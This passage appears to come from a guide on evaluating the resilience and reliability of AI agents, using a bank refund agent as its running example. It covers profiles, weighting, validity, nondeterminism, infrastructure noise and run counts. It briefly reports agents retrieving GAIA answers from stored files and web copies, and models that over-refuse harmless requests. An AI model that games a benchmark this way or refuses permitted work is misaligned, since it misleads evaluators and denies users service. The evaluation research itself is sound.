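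Testers can also hold out some types of disturbance until the final test. Suppose the bank shows its engineers 30 of the 40 types and hides the other ten. If the agent handles 90 percent of cases of the familiar types but only 70 percent of the hidden ones, and the hidden types are no harder in themselves, much of its resilience comes from preparation for specific types. The bank has to hide whole types, because a twelve-minute outage is hardly new to engineers who prepared for a ten-minute one. Even then, a disturbance the risk team didn't foresee may well be harder than the hidden ten, since the team thought of all 40 types.

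Automated search can try combinations and timings of disturbances that no person would choose. Random search is simple but mostly tests harmless cases. Guided search targets cases where failure is more likely, for instance by working out which steps a successful outcome depended on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a guided tool called Legolas, which found 20 previously unknown bugs in six mature distributed systems. Those systems were conventional software, not AI agents. Any automated search is also limited to the kinds of fault it can inject.

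People can introduce disturbances that are not on a prepared list. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email accounts, file storage and lasting memory, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. Another team could hardly repeat those interactions exactly, but it could add the disturbances the researchers discovered to its own list and inject them in a repeatable way.

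The bank can also raise the stress until the agent fails, as in a test of stress capacity. This helps with unforeseen causes because many of them affect the agent in the same few ways. A cut cable, a faulty update and a flooded data centre can all make the ledger slow or unavailable. If the agent still works correctly when the ledger is ten times slower than it has ever been, the bank doesn't need to predict what might slow the ledger down. But this only works for the parts of the system that the testers put under stress. The resent requests came from customers, so slowing the mock ledger would not have revealed the problem unless the simulated customers also resent their requests.

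## How should results on several dimensions be reported together?

Once the bank has injected its chosen disturbances, it has several scores for each agent but will buy only one. A resilience profile is a set of separate scores, one for each dimension, in place of a single total. Here are illustrative profiles of two agents:

| | Robustness | Defensibility | Recoverability | Evolvability | Average |
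|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.7125 |

### Totals, profiles and weights

With equal weights, B wins by 0.7125 to 0.70. Suppose the bank's ledger is unreliable and a separate team already looks for fraud. The bank might then choose weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, in the order of the table:

A = 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77

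B = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.71

Now A wins, although neither agent has changed. A bank that fraudsters attack every day could just as reasonably choose weights that favour B.

A total still helps a purchasing department rank 20 bids. If the department publishes its weights before the tests, nobody can later pick out the one dimension on which a favourite supplier does well. But engineers can't see from a total of 0.70 that A is bad at adapting, and a buyer can't see that A should be paired with a better fraud filter. They can see both from a profile, and readers with other priorities can use it to calculate a total with their own weights. Nobody can work out the profile from a total, so testers should publish the profile even when they also publish a total.

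The choice of weights sometimes makes little difference to the ranking. A system that is ahead on every component, for example, ranks first under any weights. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents run an online shop, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1. It also recalculates the scores with more weight on reliability, and again with business results alone. The top four of the seven models and the last-placed one kept their places both times.

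Rankings of many closely matched systems are more fragile. In a ranking of 4,576 models on six benchmarks, *BenchScope* (2026) found that the overall leader came 441st in mathematics. Removing one benchmark dropped the leader to fourth and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places, even though the removed benchmark was almost a duplicate of another. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed robot benchmark that includes recovery, recommends calculating the ranking under at least three sets of weights and reporting every reversal.

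Equally weighted dimensions can also affect the combined score unequally. If the bank's robustness and recoverability scores both come from ledger outages, outages count twice. Dimensions with more widely spread scores also have more influence. If agents' robustness scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.95 while their recoverability scores run from 0.3 to 0.9, recoverability will decide nearly every comparison.

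The bank could avoid the problem of spread by ranking the agents on each dimension and averaging the ranks. Rules based on comparisons between systems can also be harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that the ordinary mean was among the easiest rules to manipulate, because a developer could change the leaderboard by training for relatively few tasks. Mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, was the hardest to manipulate in both sets of benchmarks it studied.

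However, these rules make each result depend on which other agents are compared. A and B each win two dimensions, so their average ranks are tied. Suppose we add a weak agent C, which scores 0.50, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60. C comes last on robustness and recoverability but pushes A into third place on the other two. A's average rank is now 2 and B's is 1.5, so B wins because of an agent that the bank would never buy. Arrow's theorem, the starting point of *Beyond Arrow* (2026), implies that any general rule for merging rankings of three or more agents will sometimes let a third agent change the order of the other two, if the rule respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just copy one of the rankings.

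### Minimum thresholds

The bank could instead require a minimum score on every dimension, so that a high score on one can't make up for an unacceptable score on another. With a minimum of 0.60, A fails on evolvability and B just passes, but at 0.65 both fail and the bank can't buy either. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of research on agent reliability, recommends minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent goes into use.

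With a threshold of 0.60, an agent that scores 0.59 fails and one that scores 0.60 passes, though the difference may be well within the error of the test. Each extra threshold also adds another chance to fail by bad luck. If an agent truly meets all four minimums, but so narrowly that it has a 90 percent chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, assuming the errors are independent. With twelve such tests, the chance is 28 percent. Thresholds also give suppliers no reason to improve a score that already passes.

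It therefore makes sense to use few thresholds, and only for failures that the bank can't accept however good the other results are, such as frequent double payments. The bank can retest agents that score close to a threshold and rank those that pass by a weighted total.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, offer a detailed example of a profile for AI agents. Their four dimensions differ from the four dimensions of resilience, and robustness is the only name on both lists. The twelve measures are easiest to understand as questions about the refund agent:

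| Dimension | Measure | Question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the same request get the same result each time? |
| Consistency | Action types | Does the agent use the same mix of steps? |
| Consistency | Action order | Does it take them in the same order? |
| Consistency | Resources | Do the cost and time stay similar? |
| Robustness | Faults | Does it still succeed when tools fail? |
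| Robustness | Environment | Does it cope with a new date format in the ledger? |
| Robustness | Wording | Does it cope with a rephrased request? |
| Predictability | Calibration | Is it right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident? |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Is it more confident when it is right than when it is wrong? |
| Predictability | Brier score | How far is its confidence from the actual results? |
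| Safety | Compliance | How often does it keep to all the rules? |
| Safety | Harm severity | How bad is it when it breaks one? |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that may require web browsing, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings and refunds. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, set tools to fail with 20 percent probability, changed data formats, and prompted the agents to report their confidence.

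Reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Most models handled faults and new formats well, but rewording an instruction could still make them perform worse. Calibration clearly improved. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some recent models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

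To compare agents of different ability, the researchers tried to separate reliability from accuracy. Robustness scores divide an agent's disturbed accuracy by its own normal accuracy. Harm severity counts only the runs with a violation. Outcome consistency is calculated for each task from p, the share of attempts that succeed, and then averaged:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 percent of attempts. One always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks and scores 1. The other has a 60 percent chance on every task and scores about 0.04. (The February preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures aren't comparable with the corrected ones.)

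These dimensions are only partly separate from accuracy. An agent with 95 percent accuracy can't score below 0.81 for outcome consistency, because it has too few failures to be very inconsistent. Predictability is more closely tied to accuracy. It is measured by the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent is always 100 percent confident, this score equals its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all the agents on the airline tasks, so those agents' Brier scores partly measure accuracy.

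### What the leaderboard adds

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores of all 15 agents. The overall figure is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers left safety out because a good average could hide rare but serious harm. Five of the agents illustrate the range:

| Place | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall | Safety |
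|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The most accurate agent ranks third overall, and the tenth-ranked agent is more consistent than the sixth-ranked one, even though the sixth is more than twice as accurate. Even so, the correlation between accuracy and the overall score, calculated from the 15 published rows, is 0.92. Accuracy's correlation with the separate dimensions is 0.93 for predictability, 0.81 for safety, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

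The overall correlation is high largely because predictability varies more than the other dimensions. It ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each vary by only 0.15, so predictability dominates the average despite having only a third of the weight. The leaderboard's predictability score is the Brier score, the measure most closely tied to accuracy. Without that score, the agent in last place would rise to about eleventh. The finding that reliability "lags" accuracy also depends partly on the scales, since a robustness score that starts near 1 has little room to rise.

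Eight of the 15 agents, including the least accurate one, have a fault score that rounds to 1.00. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, faults cut the average task score by more than half. The most likely reason for the difference is that their faults were mostly permanent, while an agent whose tools fail one time in five can often try again. A fault score of 1.00 therefore shows that an agent resists a mild mixture of faults.

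The detailed pages reveal more than the leaderboard does. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a safety score of 0.96 but a harm-severity score of only 0.40. The two figures are compatible because of how the safety score combines its parts:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity) = 1 − 0.064 × 0.60 = 0.96

The model broke a rule in 6.4 percent of cases, but its violations had an average weight of 0.60, where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. If the score covers five attempts at each of the 26 tasks, it is based on only about eight violations, all graded by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The bank should read those transcripts before relying on either number.

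The researchers report that newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were much more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from stored files and copies on the web, and blocked access to both. The leaderboard has no results for the flagship models of late 2026.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the same framework to CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, but no agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing. This supports reporting consistency and predictability separately.

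Robustness is the only one of the four dimensions of resilience that the framework covers well. It covers two others indirectly. One safety rule checks whether a customer talked the agent out of the airline's policy, and the fault tests reward an agent that recovers by the end of the task, however long it takes. The researchers leave recovery from saved states to future work and recommend retesting agents as conditions change.

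The scores measure a model combined with a particular scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its loop of actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) studied nine agent benchmarks and estimated how reliable their rankings were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. The bank should therefore test the complete agents it might buy, since a leaderboard of models may not predict how they will rank.

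### Do the scores measure what their names say?

A profile with four columns is misleading if two of them measure the same thing, or if one doesn't measure what it is named for. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4 percent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper also recommends measuring the parts of a concept separately, which supports reporting results as a profile.

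The usual way to check validity is to run at least two tests of each dimension on many systems. Tests of the same dimension should rank the systems similarly (convergent validity), and more similarly than tests of different dimensions do (discriminant validity). Suppose testers measure recoverability in 30 refund agents, once with ledger outages and once with crashes of the payment tool. If the two rankings barely agree, neither test supports a general claim about how well an agent recovers.

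In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as well as benchmarks of the same ability. One popular test of social bias agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept. So if one judge model grades both robustness and recoverability, some of the agreement between the two scores may come from the judge.

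General capability is another common cause of agreement. Suppose robustness and recoverability correlate at 0.70 across the 30 agents, and each correlates at 0.80 with ordinary accuracy. The standard formula for a partial correlation removes the part that accuracy explains:

(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80²) = 0.06 ÷ 0.36 = 0.17

A buyer who already knew an agent's accuracy would learn little about its recoverability from its robustness. Someone who saw only the correlation of 0.70 between robustness and recoverability might wrongly conclude that one test could replace the other.

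Capability can explain much of the difference between models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that such a factor may mostly reflect model size. But some behaviour seems largely separate from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools, found that this tendency correlated only weakly with general capability.

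Even a single dimension can contain several abilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks using up to 192 models. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation in ability, and three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found more than one dimension within HarmBench alone, but did not establish how many. A single score for defensibility could similarly combine resistance to hidden instructions with resistance to fake receipts, even though the two may be largely unrelated.

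Low correlations between the parts of a test don't always mean the test is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. Resilience as Li and colleagues define it looks more like the Apgar score than like a single ability. Weak correlations between its four dimensions would be a reason to report all four, but they would need an explanation if they appeared between two tests of the same dimension.

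These checks are unreliable with few systems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models refused harmful tasks with how well they recognised harmless behaviour. The correlation was −0.64 among the first seven models, an apparent trade-off, but +0.02 among 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The Princeton leaderboard has only 15 agents, so its correlations of 0.31 and 0.54 are rough estimates too.

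### Trade-offs with usefulness and cost

Some real models behave like a milder version of the agent that resists every fraud by refusing every refund. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high scores on two major tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse relationship between these two abilities.

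A poor scoring formula can hide the problem. R-Judge tests whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, and 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. As Wang and colleagues point out, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. This beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unsafe and safe records, gives the same program 0.5. Testers can easily catch this kind of flaw by running every test on a trivial program before running it on real systems.

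The bank should test its agent on both fraudulent claims and valid claims that look suspicious, at several levels of strictness. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent:

| Setting | Frauds refused | Valid claims paid | Frauds paid by mistake | Valid claims refused by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 9,900 |
| Strict | 98% | 70% | 2 | 2,970 |
| Medium | 93% | 90% | 7 | 990 |
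| Lax | 80% | 97% | 20 | 297 |

The strict setting stops 18 more frauds than the lax one but refuses 2,673 more honest customers. A defensibility score based only on fraud would rank the strict setting higher. Publishing results for all the settings makes comparisons between suppliers fairer. Otherwise, one agent may look safer than another only because its supplier set it to refuse more.

Testing one agent at several settings also gives better evidence of a trade-off than a correlation across models does, because the models may differ in many other ways. The household robot experiment was similar in that it modified one agent at a time.

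Other dimensions can conflict too. An agent that learns from its customers adapts faster, but fraudsters can also influence what it learns. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit but may be less adaptable. Making an agent more consistent could therefore make it less evolvable, and a total that combines both scores would hide this conflict.

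Speed and cost should be reported beside the profile as well. In Xu's experiment, full protection against duplicate actions came with a slowdown that might be fine for 200 refunds a day but not for 200,000. Spending more doesn't always improve results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton-led project that made 21,730 test runs for about $40,000, found cases in which more reasoning effort made agents less accurate. If the bank reports cost per correctly handled request separately, it can see whether an agent's better scores are worth the extra money, and reconsider when prices change.

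## Why does the same test give different results, and how many runs are enough?

Suppose the bank tests an agent on the same 100 requests on Monday and Tuesday, without changing the agent or the mock ledger. The agent succeeds on 83 percent of them on Monday and 78 percent on Tuesday. An agent that succeeds about 80 percent of the time can easily vary by this much through chance. But if the bank had tested one supplier's agent on Monday and a rival's on Tuesday, it might have concluded that the first agent was better.

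The variation comes from the model, the machines that run it, the test environment and the grader. Testers can remove some of it and average out much of the rest if they can tell the two kinds apart.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same request always gets the same answer.

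The same test often gives different results because computers round numbers, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Inside a language model the differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent. Once the first different token appears, the model continues from different text.

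Researchers disagree about what changes the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of the many calculations that a graphics chip (GPU) runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gives exactly the same result every time. It attributes the change to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together and divides up the sums according to the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so the bank's agent could decide the same case differently at noon and at midnight.

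The laboratory tested this by asking the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different versions of the answer. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The laboratory then replaced the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the batching explanation, at least on a single set of machines.

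Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that takes the same approach in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

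### Hardware and model providers

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the hardware affects test results. They ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats, including BF16, a common 16-bit format, and FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds far less.

The largest effect was for a small reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve setups in BF16 and zero in FP32. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, over 90 percent of the model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Yet its accuracy on MATH500 varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, because answers with different wording often reach the same result and because each problem is worth only 0.2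 points, compared with 3.3 on AIME'24.

The 9.15 points are therefore close to a worst case. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than two points even on AIME'24. All four models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a large commercial model would vary.

FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

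Batch-invariant kernels remove variation within one device, but their results still depend on the chip's design, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). An outside laboratory that reruns the bank's test on newer chips may get different answers even with identical software.

A bank that reaches its model through a provider's interface can't control the chips or the batches, and may not control the settings either. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tried to give 16 models the same two sampling settings. Anthropic's interface didn't accept both together, and OpenAI's o4-mini accepted neither. Providers may also update a model between runs, which changes the system itself and isn't random variation.

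### Memory, time and network limits

An agent's results also depend on the computer where it works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six setups, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit.

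When the system strictly enforced resource limits, 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of the infrastructure, often because the system shut down a task after a momentary spike in memory use. With no limits, 0.5 percent failed for infrastructure reasons. The agent's success rate was also six points higher without limits, a larger gap than the one between many neighbours on a leaderboard.

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources prevented crashes but barely changed the score, since most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost four, because the agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many software packages and run out of memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics from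 scratch. The memory limit can therefore determine which of two models scores higher.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. Giving agents five times the usual memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends that testers publish both the guaranteed amount of memory and a higher ceiling, and that readers distrust leads of less than three points unless the setups are known to match. It confirmed the direction of the effect on several of its own models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously.

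Timing is less well studied. Anthropic noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it didn't measure the effect. Resilience tests are especially vulnerable because the agent can't tell an accidental delay from an injected one. If the bank's mock ledger shares a server with other tests, an ordinary slowdown could disturb a run that was meant to be undisturbed. The bank should therefore record every delay the agent experiences, including unplanned ones.

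An evaluation should report how many trials failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, because leaving them out can change the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. An agent that solved 70 percent of those 477 problems could score from 66.8 to 71.4 percent on the full 500.

### The judge model

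An agent's grade can change even when its work stays the same. Testers can measure this by saving the agent's outputs and grading them again. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) did this with agents, including GPT-6 Astra, that had to make software run faster. Scores from independent runs had standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points. Differences between gradings of the same work accounted for about a third of the variance, though this share is very uncertain because there were only three runs. The grader was a program that timed the code and often tried it on fresh inputs, so grades can vary even without a judge model.

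In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that does use judge scores, most of the variation came from the agent. GLM-5.1 took the same test five times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. A formal check of whether the agent had completed the task contributed 60.5 percent of the variance. The agent passed this check every time in 15 of the 32 scenarios, failed every time in one, and had mixed results in the other 16. Five runs of one model are not enough to assume that other judges are equally steady.

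Repeated grading averages out a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of cases. The judge model catches 90 percent of these violations, but it also flags 2 percent of the good cases by mistake. The reported violation rate is then:

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.029

A million trials would give the bank a very precise figure that is almost three times too high. If people grade a sample of cases and find out the judge's error rates, the bank can work backwards:

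true rate = (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

When violations are rare, the corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is really 2.5 percent, the same calculation gives a true rate of only 0.4 percent. So the bank needs a large human-graded sample, and its stated error should include the uncertainty about the judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on how to do this when certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit.

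### How much do agents' scores vary?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation was no smaller at temperature 0.

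Runs usually diverged within the first 1 percent of the text. In one case, two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole folder and fixed the bug. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports an even wider spread, with one agent's score on a single task ranging from 0.000 to 0.679. The software started from an identical state each time, so the environment couldn't explain the difference.

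Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what a test measures. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4 percent at temperature 0. Using temperature 0 to make the test repeatable would have meant testing a much weaker agent, and the results still would not have been repeatable.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times testers would need to run each agent on these 500 tasks to detect a difference. The figures below use the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

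| True difference | Runs of each agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. A bank that would switch suppliers only for a gain of five points doesn't need 36 runs. Two are enough with 500 tasks, but with 100 tasks its scores would vary more and it would need more runs.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) approaches the number of runs through reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the systems tested. If r is the reliability of one run, the reliability of an average of k runs is:

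k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The usual target is a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in average scores reflects real differences between agents. If half the variation in single-run scores is real, four runs reach that target. If only a quarter is real, it takes twelve. The number of runs needed depends on which agents are compared, because separating a good agent from a terrible one takes fewer runs than separating two good ones.

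### More tasks or more runs?

A team with a fixed budget can repeat a few tasks many times or run many tasks once. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing of coding agent and model 52 times on a single task. This shows in detail how the agents do on that task, but not how they would do on others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For n tasks run k times each:

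variance of the mean = between-task variance ÷ n + within-task variance ÷ (n × k)

The between-task variance is how much the true success rate differs from task to task, and the within-task variance is how much the result of one task changes between attempts. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of those the agent will meet.

Suppose the refund agent always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 60 percent chance on the other half. Its average is 0.80, and each task's success rate is 0.20 away from that average, so the between-task variance is 0.20² = 0.04. The within-task variance for a success rate p is p × (1 − p), which is 0 for the easy tasks and 0.24 for the hard ones, or 0.12 on average. One hundred tasks run five times give:

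0.04 ÷ 100 + 0.12 ÷ 500 = 0.00064

The standard error is 0.025, the square root of this variance, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Running 500 tasks once each takes the same number of trials but gives a variance of 0.04 ÷ 500 + 0.12 ÷ 500 = 0.00032, so the standard error is 0.018.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Trials | Standard error for new requests | Standard error for these tasks only |
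|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.011 | 0.007 |

If the bank wants to predict how the agent will handle new requests, running 500 tasks once is better than running 100 tasks 50 times, and it takes a tenth as many trials. With only 100 tasks, more repetition cannot bring the standard error below 0.020.

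Repetition helps more when a system's results vary more from run to run. In the bank's example, unlimited repetition would halve the standard error from a single run. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and found that repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14 percent for a typical model and 23 percent for the most variable one. About 80 percent of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so there was little variation to average out.

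Agents are probably less consistent than this. Bjarnason and colleagues' published figures imply that in two of their configurations, 27 and 37 percent of tasks had mixed results over five attempts. In *AgentLens*, half the scenarios had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues caution that their result covers single answers at a low temperature, not agents that use tools. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, which is enough for a rough estimate of both variances.

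New tasks also cost more than new runs, since somebody has to write each one and decide on the correct result. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per task:

k = √(within-task variance ÷ between-task variance × cost of a new task ÷ cost of a run)

If a new refund case costs the bank $24 to prepare and a run costs $2, the best number of runs per case is √(3 × 12) = 6. For the same total budget, six runs per case give a standard error 28 percent smaller than one run does. Five runs would be almost as good.

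### Two kinds of accuracy in NIST's guidance

The last two columns of the bank's table measure different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls performance on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on all similar questions generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is what the bank needs when it reruns the same 100 cases after every software change to check that nothing has broken. To decide whether to let the agent handle next month's customers, it needs generalized accuracy, which has the wider margin of error.

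A common mistake is to treat 100 tasks run five times each as 500 independent results. For the bank, this gives a standard error of 0.018, when the correct value is 0.025 for generalized accuracy and 0.015 for benchmark accuracy. On Zhou and colleagues' data, the same mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

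The NIST report recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they mean and which assumptions they make. It also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, statistical models that estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes a trial with 22 language models and three benchmarks, in which the mixed models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The mixed models require more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

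Mixed models also estimate the two variances separately. In NIST's example, a group of language models averaged about 83 percent on each of two question sets. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The language models answered each table question more consistently across attempts, but their success varied more from question to question. By Miller's formula, extra table questions would be more useful than extra runs, while repetition would help more with the logic questions. For the bank, difficulty estimates could also reveal a refund case that every agent gets "wrong" because someone marked the wrong decision as correct.

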